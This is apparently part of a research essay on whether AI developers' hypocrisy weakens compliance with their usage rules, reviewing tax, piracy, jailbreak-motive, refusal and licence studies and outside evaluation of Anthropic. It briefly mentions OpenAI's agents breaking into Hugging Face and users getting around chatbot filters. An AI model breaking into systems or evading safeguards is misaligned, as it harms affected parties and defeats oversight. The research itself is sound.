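People who came to believe that the rich appealed more often thought the system was more unfair, but they weren't more likely to appeal themselves. Raising people's estimate of the rich appeal rate by 10 percentage points changed their own chance of appealing by about −0.3 points, indistinguishable from zero. Learning about similar households had no effect either. But each additional $100 of expected savings raised the chance of an appeal by 1.3 points, from a base of 45.5 per cent.

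Participants did resent the rich. Almost a third were willing to pay $30 to stop the researchers from helping a household in the richest 1 per cent to appeal, whereas only 4.2 per cent would pay to stop them from helping one of the poorest. But this resentment did not change what participants did about their own taxes. Holz and colleagues had asked 84 experts to predict the results, and 70 per cent expected news about the rich to make people appeal more. Predictions about how hypocrisy affects compliance with AI rules may be too confident for the same reason, since it is easy to assume that angry people will act on their anger.

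The Dallas result is limited because most people consider appeals quite acceptable, so few homeowners felt guilt that the news could relieve. Holz and colleagues accept that a bad example could matter more for stigmatized conduct. The rich households also hadn't made the tax rules. A county assessor who quietly undervalued his own house might have provoked a stronger reaction.

### Appeals to fairness

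If unfairness discourages people from paying taxes, messages about fairness might encourage them, but the evidence is mixed. In the 1990s, Minnesota's tax department sent some residents a letter about the services that taxes pay for and others a letter saying that most people pay in full. Marsha Blumenthal, Charles Christian and Joel Slemrod found little or no evidence that either letter increased compliance. British letters telling late payers that most people pay on time got more of them to pay promptly, but they also reminded people that the tax office already knew what they owed. The Minnesota experiment is a better test of morale because the state was asking people to report income that it might never find out about.

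The people a message describes may also matter. In *Trickle Down Tax Morale*, an online experiment in Kenya, Australia, the United States, the Philippines and South Africa, a message about rich people behaving in a public-spirited way raised tax morale, while a message about what most people do had no effect. Participants presumably expected most people to pay and the rich not to, so only the message about the rich surprised them. The experiment measured attitudes, not tax payments.

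*Paying Your Fair Share* (Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2024) provides firmer evidence from a field experiment on property tax. The experiment changed households' beliefs about the average tax rate others paid, and found that people were willing to pay more when they thought others were contributing their fair share. This may seem to conflict with the Dallas result, but a homeowner who hears that a neighbour has filed an appeal doesn't learn what he ends up paying, so she can't judge directly whether she is carrying more than her share, as she could if she knew his tax rate.

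### What a software licence asks

Someone who buys a computer program usually buys permission to use it on certain terms. Suppose Nadia runs a design studio with eight employees, each with a computer, and has paid for five copies of a drawing program. The licence lets her install it on only five of the computers. It also forbids her to lend it to a friend or use the cheap student edition for paying clients.

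Breaking the licence is easy because copying takes nothing away from the vendor. A shop would notice if Nadia stole three chairs, but installing three more copies leaves the vendor's stock, accounts and customers unchanged, and the evidence is on computers in her own studio. The vendor might learn of it from an angry former employee or from an audit, if the licence allows one.

Vendors have responded by making programs check in over the internet or by running them on their own servers. These programs differ from ones that run unmonitored much as a hosted AI model differs from one whose weights anyone can download. The difference also resembles that between wages and cash in hand, because the vendor gets its information from a system that Nadia doesn't control. She might still buy eight licences from a vendor she hates if its program counts users.

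### The excuses pirates give

The sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued in 1957 that most offenders accept society's rules and need some way to quiet their consciences. They described five "techniques of neutralisation". Nadia could use all of them:

- Denying responsibility: the program costs so much that she had no choice.
- Denying injury: she would never have bought three more copies, so the vendor has lost nothing.
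- Denying the victim: the vendor overcharges everyone and deserves it.
- Condemning the condemners: the vendor copied half of its features from a rival.
- Appealing to higher loyalties: she has to keep her staff in work.

Accusing someone of hypocrisy is a way of condemning the condemners, and accusing them of greed is a way of denying the victim. Such excuses can also be true. If Nadia really wouldn't have bought the extra copies, the vendor has lost no sale, but an honest competitor who paid for eight licences has lost some of his advantage.

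Excuses seem to be a poor predictor of who pirates software. In a 2007 survey of American university students, Sameer Hinduja tested nine techniques of neutralisation (ways of excusing rule-breaking) and found that they were only weakly related to whether a student had pirated software online. Presumably, many people who pay for software also think that software companies are greedy, while many who pirate it never consider the question.

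Price makes it especially difficult to isolate the effect of perceived greed on piracy. A user has more reason to call a vendor greedy if its program costs £600 rather than £60, but also saves ten times as much by copying it. Perceived greed and piracy would therefore be correlated across programs even if nobody cared about greed. A useful study would have to compare people who faced the same price and could copy the program equally easily, but differed in how greedy they thought the vendor was.

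### Warnings that backfire

Copyright owners have often tried to frighten people out of piracy. Kate Whitman, Zahra Murad and Joe Cox tested such warnings on 962 adults. A threatening message reduced women's intentions to pirate by 52 per cent but raised men's by 18 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Anti-piracy campaigns encourage piracy in men* (2024). An educational approach had no effect on either sex, as the University of Portsmouth's *Digital piracy research reveals surprising gender differences* reports. Whitman attributes the increase among men to the reactance that Brehm described.

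Whether such a warning does more harm than good depends on how much men and women pirate to begin with. If a campaign reached equal numbers of men and women, a rise of 18 per cent among men would outweigh a fall of 52 per cent among women only if the men initially intended to pirate about 2.9 times as much as the women. That is possible for some kinds of material but unlikely for others. The risk is greater for a vendor whose customers are mostly men.

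Threatening messages increased the intention to pirate most among people with the most favourable attitudes to piracy, so a warning may provoke its intended audience the most. But PsyPost notes that the research relied on what people in Britain said they intended to do. Someone annoyed by a threat may report a stronger intention to pirate without downloading any more films. The messages also revealed nothing about the conduct of the companies behind them, so the research is evidence about tone, not about greed or hypocrisy.

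### Is the grievance a cause or an excuse?

Suppose 1,000 people use a program, of whom 200 copy it and 800 pay. Beforehand, 30 per cent of each group thought the vendor was greedy, so this belief did not affect who copied. Afterwards, half of the 140 copiers who had not thought so start calling the vendor greedy because it makes them feel better. A survey taken now would find that 65 per cent of copiers and 30 per cent of payers call the vendor greedy. It would look as though resentment drives people to piracy, even though the extra resentment among copiers developed after they had copied the program.

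The order of events helps to show whether a grievance causes copying or only excuses it. A researcher could ask people what they think of a vendor when they start a free trial, then see who uses an unlicensed copy when the trial ends. A grievance that appears only after the copying can't have caused it. The tax research by Cullen and colleagues has a similar advantage because it uses presidential election results, which taxpayers can't make up as an excuse. Asking about grievances first still doesn't settle the question, because someone who already plans to copy the program may complain about the vendor in advance.

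A better study would randomly assign users a grievance against the vendor. Some would read a true story about the vendor using a rival's software without a licence, and others would read an equally unflattering story about its slow customer service. Price, features and the chance of being caught would stay the same for everyone. If the first group copied more, hypocrisy would be the likely reason, because both groups had read something bad about the vendor. The vendor is unlikely to help with such a study, but researchers could use real scandals if they could find records of unlicensed use from before and after.

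Researchers could also offer pirates a way to act on principle without saving money. Nadia says she won't enrich a greedy vendor, so they could let her keep the three copies if she pays their full price to a charity. Accepting would show that she objected to the vendor, while refusing would show that she mostly wanted to keep the money. Most people would probably accept at a low price and refuse at a high one, and the price at which they stopped would show how much the principle was worth to them.

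An excuse can also help cause the act it excuses. Sykes and Matza thought that people prepare their justifications beforehand, and that this makes the act possible. Nadia may want to save the money but not be willing to copy the program until she reads that its maker copies too. In the notation used for the poll tax, the story lowers her reluctance, i, while her reason for copying is still the saving, x. Fixing the vendor's conduct would then stop her, but only if the saving was small enough for her original reluctance to outweigh it. Whether a rule-breaker's complaint is sincere therefore matters less than whether she would have obeyed without it.

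### When a breach can hurt someone else

The victim of tax evasion or software piracy is usually large, and each breach costs it very little. The Treasury won't miss the plumber's £100, and a big vendor won't miss Nadia's three licences, so the plumber and Nadia can tell themselves they have hurt nobody. A programmer who uses OpenAI's models to grade a few of her own model's answers can tell herself the same. Where an AI rule mainly protects a company's income, tax evasion and piracy are reasonable guides to how people will treat it.

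Other AI rules protect particular people. Someone who uses an image model to make sexual pictures of a classmate has an obvious victim, and the developer's use of pirated training data doesn't make the classmate any less hurt. Denying the injury or the victim is much harder here, so resentment of the developer provides little excuse. The difficult cases lie in between. A lawyer who skips the human check on a model's advice probably won't harm a client, and she may never find out if she does.

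The same rise in non-compliance also affects tax revenue and safety differently. If evasion rises from 3 to 12 per cent of the tax due, as it roughly did under the poll tax, the council collects 88 per cent instead of 97, a loss of about 9 per cent of its revenue. If the share of people who break a safety rule rises from 3 to 12 per cent, the number of violations quadruples. Harm to third parties would probably rise by less than that, since people who start breaking a rule because they resent its maker are likely to be less dangerous than those who were already breaking it to do harm. But a developer can't make up for an injury caused by a misused model the way a tax office can make up for a bad year by collecting more in the next one.

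## Evidence from people who break AI developers' rules

Studies of tax evaders and software pirates are only indirect evidence about people who break AI developers' rules. There is less research on the rule-breakers themselves, and little of it was designed to test the effects of hypocrisy. But researchers have asked several groups of them why they break the rules, and most of the reasons they give have little to do with the developer's conduct.

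### Users who get round restrictions

Soon after the release of ChatGPT, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who tried to make language models produce output that the developers had tried to prevent (*Summon a Demon and Bind It*, 2023). Most did it for fun, and curiosity was another common reason. Many were worried about what might happen if careless people used the models. Some did it for a living or hoped to, and many liked the attention it got them on social media.

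One man came close to defiance, because he wanted the public to see that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, didn't have the technology under control. He also doubted one of the company's restrictions, since he didn't think it mattered whether a model said racist things. Censorship and corporate motives came up in the interviews, but the researchers' account of why people break AI developers' rules includes neither.

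Inie and colleagues started with the people who posted most about the activity in public, then asked them to suggest others. This method is more likely to find enthusiasts than fraudsters. *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), which looked at real-world cases, found less innocent motives, with people often misusing the technology for money or reputation.

Other users just want the content that filters block. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) describes Reddit users who asked one another how to get around companion chatbots' filters because they wanted more sexual role-play than the filters allowed. They would presumably want it just as much if the company had done nothing wrong.

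Users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, complained more about the rules themselves. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) reports that many accused the system of blocking innocent videos without explanation, and that some treated its restrictions as puzzles to solve. Yet users also told one another to respect the dead and not to use celebrities' faces without consent, so people can resist a company's filter and still care about the harm it is meant to prevent. The Sora users' complaints about unclear and excessive rules concern procedural justice more than hypocrisy.

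Annoyance with restrictions is fairly common. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked users of AI assistants what frustrated them, and 26 answers, or 15.3 per cent, were about censorship. But an annoyed user may put up with the restriction. Polls on trust in AI companies don't show whether people comply either, since someone can distrust a company and still follow its rules out of habit or concern for others. Similarly, the Texas homeowners described earlier resented the rich but didn't change what they did about their own taxes.

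Many users may rarely encounter a restriction. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) sampled chatbot replies from two large collections of conversations and found that about 2.5 per cent were refusals in one and fewer than 1 per cent in the other. Refusals were no more common before a complaint than elsewhere.

### What people do after a refusal

Most users notice that a rule exists when a model refuses a request. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used the randomness in models' answers to measure what users do after a refusal. The same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes grants a nearly identical one, so comparing the two groups of users shows roughly what effect the refusal had.

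Kireyev had enough data for 13 comparisons, each covering one model and one set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance that the user wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The records can't show whether the people who left gave up or switched to another company's model, but leaving is a common response, as the experiments on distrust suggested.

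One group of GPT-3.5 users was more persistent. After a refusal, 78 per cent of their follow-up messages that contained any text repeated or escalated the request. About 17 per cent used tactics typical of attempts to get around a model's restrictions, compared with under 5 per cent after the model had complied. Kireyev didn't measure motives, and some of these people may have been retrying a harmless request that the model should have granted.

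The wording of a refusal affects how people feel about it. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 Americans to imagine having either an innocent or a harmful reason for a request, then to rate the model's reply. They rated flat refusals worst and refusals with an explanation somewhat better. The best-rated alternative to a full answer was a partial one, which gave general information but nothing the person could act on. It lowered positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

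Whether the imagined reason was innocent or harmful made almost no difference by itself. People mostly liked getting an answer. The partial answers were deliberately vague and didn't disclose that anything had been left out. Each participant saw at most two of them, so the experiment doesn't show how people would feel once they noticed the pattern, and some might well call it dishonest.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a series of 18 replies. Explaining a refusal made people more satisfied with it when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. The model refused because it lacked reliable information, not for safety reasons. People preferred false answers to these refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. Evidently, people can dislike refusals without holding a grudge against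 the model's developer.

A moral explanation may make things worse. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) used chatbots to try to persuade people who had posted toxic comments on Reddit to be more civil. Appeals to norms made some people reflect, but often came across as condescending. One person objected to being made responsible for the state of the site. AI users could make the same complaint about contracts that hold them responsible for a model's output.

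None of these wording experiments measured whether people went on to follow the rule. Kireyev provides limited evidence from one version of GPT-4, where short refusals reduced the chance of another message by 16.6 percentage points and long ones by 9.6. But the model determined the length of each refusal, perhaps based on the request, which could also explain the difference. Users who wrote again may also have been trying to get around the refusal.

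### Developers who drop licence terms

Developers who build on AI models leave better records than users do, because many publish their code and its licence. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced models from Hugging Face into about 136,000 code projects on GitHub. Many AI licences require anyone who builds on a model to pass its restrictions on to the next user. The researchers checked 362,424 links between a model and a project, and judged that 35.5 per cent broke the model's terms. Projects that used a model with an AI-specific licence kept a licence of that kind only 0.4 per cent of the time.

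The violation rate depends heavily on how one reads the licences. On the same data, the European Union's table of compatible licences gives a rate of 3.2 per cent, and a table from an earlier study gives 1.1 per cent. Jewitt and colleagues say their own table is more accurate because it includes the special conditions in AI licences. That is a good reason to prefer it, but it may overcount violations. A program that only downloads a model when somebody runs it doesn't contain a copy, so it is debatable whether its author has to pass on the terms. A missing clause also doesn't show that anyone used the model for something the licence forbids.

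Jewitt and colleagues suggest that programmers drop restrictions because of convenience, limited awareness and perhaps the default settings on platforms, but licence files can't show intent and the researchers didn't ask any programmers. About 92 per cent of the projects built on permissively licensed models had a permissive licence themselves, as did about 91 per cent of projects overall. Programmers seem to choose much the same licence whatever the model's terms are, which looks more like habit than protest, since someone protesting against a restriction would have to have read it.

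Copyleft licences, which require people to share what they build on the same terms, survived much better, at 25.3 per cent. Jewitt and colleagues attribute this to developers who are committed to sharing. If they are right, a licence survives better when the people it binds believe in its purpose, as the theory of legitimacy predicts. But copyleft is much older than AI licences, so programmers may understand it better.

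Licences also tend to loosen when developers adapt one model from another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 320,065 pairs of original and adapted models and found that the licence changed in about 15 per cent of them, usually to a looser one. The licence for Google's Gemma models restricts sexual content and must accompany any copy, but when it was replaced, the new licence most often had no such conditions. The paper infers that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action. Carelessness could also explain many of the changes, because about 30 per cent of adapted models had documentation labelled as automatically generated, and some of their makers may never have thought about the licence.

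A better test of defiance would follow the same licence over time. If programmers began dropping Meta's terms more often after a scandal at Meta but kept other companies' terms as often as before, carelessness would be a poor explanation.

### Rival companies

The companies accused of distilling American models have said little in public about their reasons. China's commerce ministry made the accusation of a double standard after the alleged copying, so it may be an excuse rather than a cause. The alleged use of false accounts also looks more like evasion than open protest, though even a company acting in protest might hide its distillation to avoid losing access at once. Turning down permission to train on a rival's outputs at a price the company could easily afford would be stronger evidence of protest.

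Companies that loosened their own safety promises, such as Anthropic, mostly cited competition as the reason. That isn't a complaint about hypocrisy, because a competitor that never promised to pause doesn't break its word by continuing. A company may prefer to cite competition because it sounds better than wanting more revenue, but the two motives are hard to separate here, and either could explain the decision without resentment.

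### Students and freelancers

Universities' rules about AI are a useful comparison because teachers can rarely enforce them. For *Wording Matters* (2026), Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues collected 694 policy documents from 101 American universities and interviewed 20 students and 20 teachers about the nine most common rules.

Students paid attention to enforcement. One described a course that banned AI but had no apparent consequences for using it. Another said students wouldn't follow a complete ban after seeing classmates ignore one and get better marks. This fits the experiments in which bad examples from peers made people break rules more often.

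Students who broke the rule didn't always reject it. One used AI in a course that prohibited it but never copied its text, and felt the work was still their own. Others hid their use because they expected a teacher to think they were lazy or mark them down. One didn't ask for permission for fear of learning that AI was forbidden. When a teacher openly accepted AI and asked only for a citation, citing it felt routine.

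Stigma around AI use can persist even when the rules are permissive. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) found that computing students concealed their AI use in courses whose policies they described as highly permissive. A university that counted undisclosed use as defiance would therefore include some students who hid it out of shame.

The excuses students give are mostly about their own work. Kim, Toyama and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 students for *It's OK Because* and identified 23 justifications for using AI in essays, some of which excused knowing violations. They sorted these into six groups, including claims that nobody was harmed, that the AI contributed little, and that the student learned more by using it. No group is specifically about the teacher's conduct, though a complaint about a teacher could be part of denying responsibility. Students often came up with their justifications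 afterwards, and the justifications weren't always consistent.

American students have criticised professors as hypocritical for using AI in their teaching while forbidding students to use it. But the interviews suggest that fear, unclear rules and classmates' behaviour better explain why students break the rules.

Unclear rules also cause trouble at work. Hwang, Wong and colleagues studied freelancers and their clients in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026). Freelancers most commonly disclosed their use of AI only when a client asked, partly because they assumed the client could already tell. Clients were much less confident that they could, and wanted to be told. The two sides also disagreed about what counted as a minor task, so a freelancer can break a rule about minor tasks while believing that she is following it. Many freelancers saw drafting an email as minor, while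 clients thought it depended on the recipient.

### An experiment that would test the claim

No published experiment seems to have told people that an AI developer breaks its own safety rule and then measured whether they follow it. The closest is *AI-washing* (2025), which varied what a company said about its use of AI and what it did. Participants felt much more betrayed by a company that falsely denied using AI than by one whose denial was true, with average ratings of 5.51 and 4.37. When a company boasted of using AI, whether the boast was true made no clear difference. The company didn't ask participants to follow a rule, so the experiment can't show whether those who felt betrayed would have disobeyed one.

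A suitable experiment could use a harmless stand-in for the rule that a person must check a model's advice. Participants would use a chatbot to answer factual questions on behalf of a stranger, who would lose a few pence from a bonus for each wrong answer. The chatbot's developer would ask them to check every answer against a reference sheet. Participants would earn more by answering more questions, so the time they spent checking would reduce their earnings. They would know that the developer would never see what they did and that nobody would punish them.

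Beforehand, several developers would do the same task, so that the researchers could truthfully describe one who had checked his answers or one who hadn't. Participants would be divided at random into five groups:

| Group | What participants learn | Does the developer earn a bonus when they check? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | The developer checked his own answers | No |
| Hypocritical | The developer skipped the checks | No |
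| Self-interested | The developer checked his own answers | Yes |
| Both | The developer skipped the checks | Yes |
| Bad example | The developer checked, but another participant didn't | No |

Everyone would also learn how often the chatbot is wrong, so that a developer's carelessness wouldn't change their beliefs about the risk.

The main outcome would be the share of people who check their answers. The bad-example group would help separate the effect of hypocrisy from the ordinary spread of rule-breaking, like the comparison suggested earlier for the coins task. The groups in which the developer earns a bonus would show how much of any drop in checking comes from self-interest.

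The researchers could test for defiance by adding a final round in which participants earn extra money for checking. Someone who still refused would be giving up money to break the rule. If such refusals were more common in the hypocritical group than in the others, a desire to save time couldn't explain the difference.

Suppose 60 per cent of people in the consistent-developer group check. With about 1,530 people in each group, or roughly 7,650 in total, the researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 55 per cent. This is slightly fewer participants than in the coins task. If the consistent and hypocritical groups complied equally, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.5 points either way. Hypocrisy could then have at most a small effect on compliance with a rule like this one, which would count against the claim that it seriously erodes compliance.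 The claim would also fail if compliance fell just as far in the bad-example group as in the hypocritical group, because the developer's example would do no more harm than anybody else's.

A developer whom participants have only just heard of may provoke less feeling than OpenAI or Anthropic, so a null result wouldn't rule out an effect for famous companies. Researchers could apply Kireyev's method to those companies' chat records to see whether OpenAI's users became more likely to retry a refused request after its agents broke into Hugging Face, compared with users of a rival's model over the same weeks. Such news probably also attracts newcomers who want to test the model's limits, so the comparison should include only people who were already using either model before the story broke.

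## How developers should justify restrictions

No one has tested whether hypocrisy makes people break AI rules, so developers have to rely on evidence from other settings. Some studies measured what people did when a rule came with a particular justification, while others measured only what people thought of the rule or its maker. Recommendations that nobody has tested directly have to be inferred from experiments on something similar.

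| Recommendation | Closest evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Separate safety rules from commercial terms | A fee worked when it protected a bystander, but not when it protected the person charging it | Inferred |
| Name the people a rule protects | Hospital staff used more soap when signs mentioned patients | Tested on compliance |
| Admit the company's own interest | People were less sceptical of firms that acknowledged a benefit to themselves | Tested only on attitudes |
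| Follow the rule internally or explain the exemption | Bad examples spread among equals | Inferred |
| Announce and explain changes to commitments | A change of position seemed less hypocritical when people knew its cause | Tested only on attitudes |
| Give users reasons | Rule-breakers on Facebook reoffended less after a message about its procedures | Tested on compliance |
| Offer an appeal | A chance to speak made decisions seem fairer | Tested only on attitudes |
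| Let outsiders check | Brazilian municipalities collected more property tax after clean audits | Inferred |

### Saying whom a rule protects

A developer should publish the rules that protect the public separately from those that protect its revenue. The fee experiment by Nosenzo and colleagues supports this, because the fee worked only when it protected somebody other than the person charging it. If a company calls both kinds safety rules, users who notice that one protects revenue may start to doubt the others. This is a guess, since nobody has measured whether suspicion spreads from one rule to another.

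Companies can sort their rules by asking whether they would waive them for money. A ban on distilling a model protects sales if a customer can buy an exemption without showing that the copy will be safe. If the company would not sell an exemption at any price without adequate safeguards, the ban protects the public, even if it also benefits the company. Many existing clauses would turn out to serve both purposes, and companies should split these into separate rules.

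In *It's Not All About Me* (2011), the psychologists Adam Grant and David Hofmann tested signs above soap and gel dispensers in an American hospital. A sign reminding staff that clean hands protect patients raised the use of soap and gel by about a third, whereas one saying that they protect staff made no clear difference. Nurses and doctors already care about patients and accept that they should wash their hands, so naming the beneficiary may do less for a rule people dispute. It still seems worth trying where the beneficiary is obvious. For example, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review legal advice from its models, and it could add that a client usually can't tell when a model has invented a precedent.

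Companies should also admit when they profit from a rule. In *When Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (2003), Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier found that people became sceptical of a firm that claimed purely public-spirited motives for something that plainly benefited it. Acknowledging the benefit reduced the scepticism. Like the finding that people forgive hypocrites who confess to the failing, this is evidence about opinions. Users might think better of an honest company without obeying its rules more often.

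### Following the rule internally and explaining changes

A developer that requires customers to check a model's medical advice should require the same of its own staff when they use the model for similar work. If it needs an exemption, it should publish the reason, who may use the exemption, and what replaces the missing protection. For a hacking test without filters, the replacement might be a sealed network and an employee who watches the test and can stop it. If the arrangement fails, as it did in 2026, the company should tell users before they hear about it elsewhere.

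The evidence that users comply more when developers follow their own safety rules is indirect. People in the traffic-light game broke the rule more often after seeing others break it, but those others were their equals. The one experiment in which a selfish leader asked others for a sacrifice was inconclusive. The stronger reason for developers to follow their own safety rules is that the rules prevent accidents, even if no user notices.

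When a company weakens a commitment, it should announce the change before it takes effect, show the old and new wording side by side, and say what it will do instead. An explanation makes the change look less hypocritical, and advance notice gives those who relied on the promise, such as employees or business customers, time to object or leave. Companies shouldn't expect any of these repairs to improve compliance quickly. In Britain, evasion of local tax stayed high for years after the government abolished the poll tax.

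### Reasons, penalties and appeals

Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz (1978) had someone ask 120 people who were about to use a university photocopier for permission to go first. When the favour was small, 60 per cent agreed without being given a reason, and 94 per cent agreed when told that the person was in a rush. An empty reason ("because I have to make copies") worked just as well, at 93 per cent. When the favour was large, the empty reason made no difference. 24 per cent agreed with or without it, compared with 42 per cent for the real reason, though with about 25 people in each of these groups, that gap could be due to chance.

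AI companies often give empty reasons, such as "for safety". If the photocopier result applies to AI restrictions, such phrases may be enough for a user who loses nothing by complying, but not for one who has to give up a project. Developers should therefore give the most specific explanations for the rules that burden users most.

The discussion site Reddit provides evidence on rules that people really break. In an experiment on 2,190 discussions in its science forum, J. Nathan Matias (2019) put announcements of the forum's rules at the top of a random selection, which raised newcomers' compliance by about 8 percentage points. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert analyzed a sample of 32 million posts and found that moderators were less likely to remove a user's later posts if they had explained earlier removals. Explanations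 from software seemed to work about as well as those from people. This study wasn't an experiment, and moderators may have explained removals mostly to users who looked willing to learn. But the result for software is encouraging for companies that can't have an employee write to every user.

Justifying a penalty takes more care than justifying a rule. Authorities often justify penalties as deterrence, but in five experiments reported in *On Sanction-Goal Justifications* (2017), Marlon Mooijman and colleagues found that people complied less when an authority said a penalty was meant to deter them than when it gave no justification or said that offenders deserved it. The researchers attributed the difference to people feeling distrusted by the authority. This feeling was weaker when the penalty was aimed at somebody else, and it reduced compliance less when people saw the authority as legitimate.

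AI companies are badly placed on both counts because their penalties apply to every customer and their legitimacy is in doubt. A company that emails customers to say it monitors accounts "to deter abuse" treats them as likely abusers. It could instead say that it closes accounts used for fraud because fraudsters have robbed people. This wording is equally honest and directs the threat at people who have done something wrong.

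Developers could also ask users for a specific promise. In *What Are the Perils of Voluntary Compliance?*, the legal scholar Yuval Feldman describes research with Eyal Pe'er in which pledges reduced dishonesty more than fines did, even among habitual liars. Someone downloading an image model might have to type a promise not to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent, since ticking a box under long terms is unlikely to have the same effect.

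The evidence for appeals concerns perceived fairness. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) set students work goals and varied whether and when the students could comment. Those who spoke before the decision thought it fairest. Those who spoke only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, still thought it fairer than those with no say did. A developer should therefore let a customer respond before closing her account, unless waiting would put somebody in danger.

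A developer should also publish which violations lead to which penalties, and stick to that list. In the experiments on paid punishers, sharing recovered once punishers could fine only people who had kept everything. Limiting its power in this way may do more to encourage compliance than a courteous tone, which doesn't require the developer to give anything up.

### Letting outsiders check

Users can't see whether a company follows its own rules, so someone outside the company has to check. The closest evidence that such checks affect compliance comes from the Brazilian audits described earlier, in which unfavorable findings were associated with lower tax revenue. An outside check is therefore a risk for a company that breaks its own rules. It is unknown whether AI users would react as Brazilian taxpayers did.

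In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in categories set in advance, but it decides what falls into those categories.

OpenAI plans to let outside groups test its models during training. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that OpenAI says it doesn't want to approve whole reports, but it usually removes secret details, and reviewers can disclose that it made large cuts. Two people who knew about the talks said that until at least 5 October, both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted strict control over what reviewers could publish. The companies were worried about trade secrets,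 and one idea was to ban reviewers from working at two companies at once.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's short summary doesn't mention who may publish or redact the findings. If the accord leaves that open, a company could meet the pledge by hiring an auditor whose report nobody else sees.

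| Arrangement | Who can publish | Who can redact | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | Anthropic, within categories that it interprets itself | Whatever Anthropic places in those categories |
| OpenAI's assessors | The assessors, though OpenAI can ask for a delay | OpenAI, for confidential information | Anything confidential or outside the agreed scope |
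| Auditors under the accord | Not specified in Anthropic's summary | Not specified in Anthropic's summary | Whether companies will choose demanding auditors |

In METR's first major publication after the October announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider right than the one it described in October. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August, held about fifteen interviews and took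 no payment apart from free use of the models.

The access still produced findings that embarrass Anthropic and that outsiders would not otherwise have had. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold.

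SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed such ties. The November findings suggest that METR's staff are willing to contradict Anthropic, but the findings don't address the complaint about authority. Rubio-Licht quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as a duty for companies to fix what testers find.

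METR's November work examined the pace of Anthropic's research and the risks of automating it, which few users are asking about. A customer who suspects a double standard wants to know whether the company's staff follow the rules she has to follow. To encourage compliance, developers should ask a reviewer to check this rule by rule and publish the answers. The reviewer could usually report, without revealing a trade secret, whether an exemption was in force and whether somebody supervised it.

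### Rewriting a distillation clause

Suppose a company called Larch has this invented clause in its usage policy:

> For safety, you may not use our models or their outputs to train, test or improve any other AI system. We may close your account at any time if we believe you have broken this rule.

The clause covers far more than any danger could justify. For example, it forbids a student from training a spam filter on a few hundred of the model's answers. Larch gives safety as the only reason for the clause, although it obviously also protects Larch from competition, and Larch doesn't say who would be less safe without it. The clause is also a double standard, because Larch trains on its customers' conversations unless they opt out. Larch can close an account merely because it believes the customer broke the clause, without hearing the customer's side.

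Here is a better version:

> You may not use our models' answers to train a model to hack computers or to help make biological or chemical weapons. Our models have safeguards against these uses, and a model trained on their answers may not. This safety rule protects the people whom such a model could help to attack. Supervised researchers can apply for an exemption under published conditions, which our own staff must also meet. To protect our income, we also require a licence if you use more than 10,000 of our models' answers a year to train a model that competes with ours. Grading another model's answers counts as training, and the limit applies to each person or organisation, however many accounts they have. If we think you have broken a rule, we will tell you which one and hear you before we close your account. If waiting could put someone in danger, we will suspend the account first and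 hear you within a week. Someone who took no part in the decision will consider any appeal. Each year an outside reviewer will check whether we follow the safety rule ourselves, and may publish the findings without our approval.

Larch has split the clause into two rules because customers can pay for an exemption from the second but not the first. In the first, the safety rule, Larch now names the dangerous uses and the possible victims, and admits that its own researchers sometimes need an exemption. In the second, it openly states the rule's commercial purpose. The second rule's limit leaves room for the student, and for the programmer who wants to grade a few answers from her own small assistant. The limit has to apply to each organisation rather than each account, because the Chinese companies that Anthropic accused had about 24,000 accounts in total. With a limit of 10,000 answers per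 account, they could have taken 240 million.

The third rule gives Larch less discretion over penalties and puts the hearing before the decision, when a hearing seems to improve perceived fairness most. Larch still trains on customers' writing by default, and rewording can't remove that double standard. Larch would have to ask permission first or explain why its training does less harm than its customers' training does.

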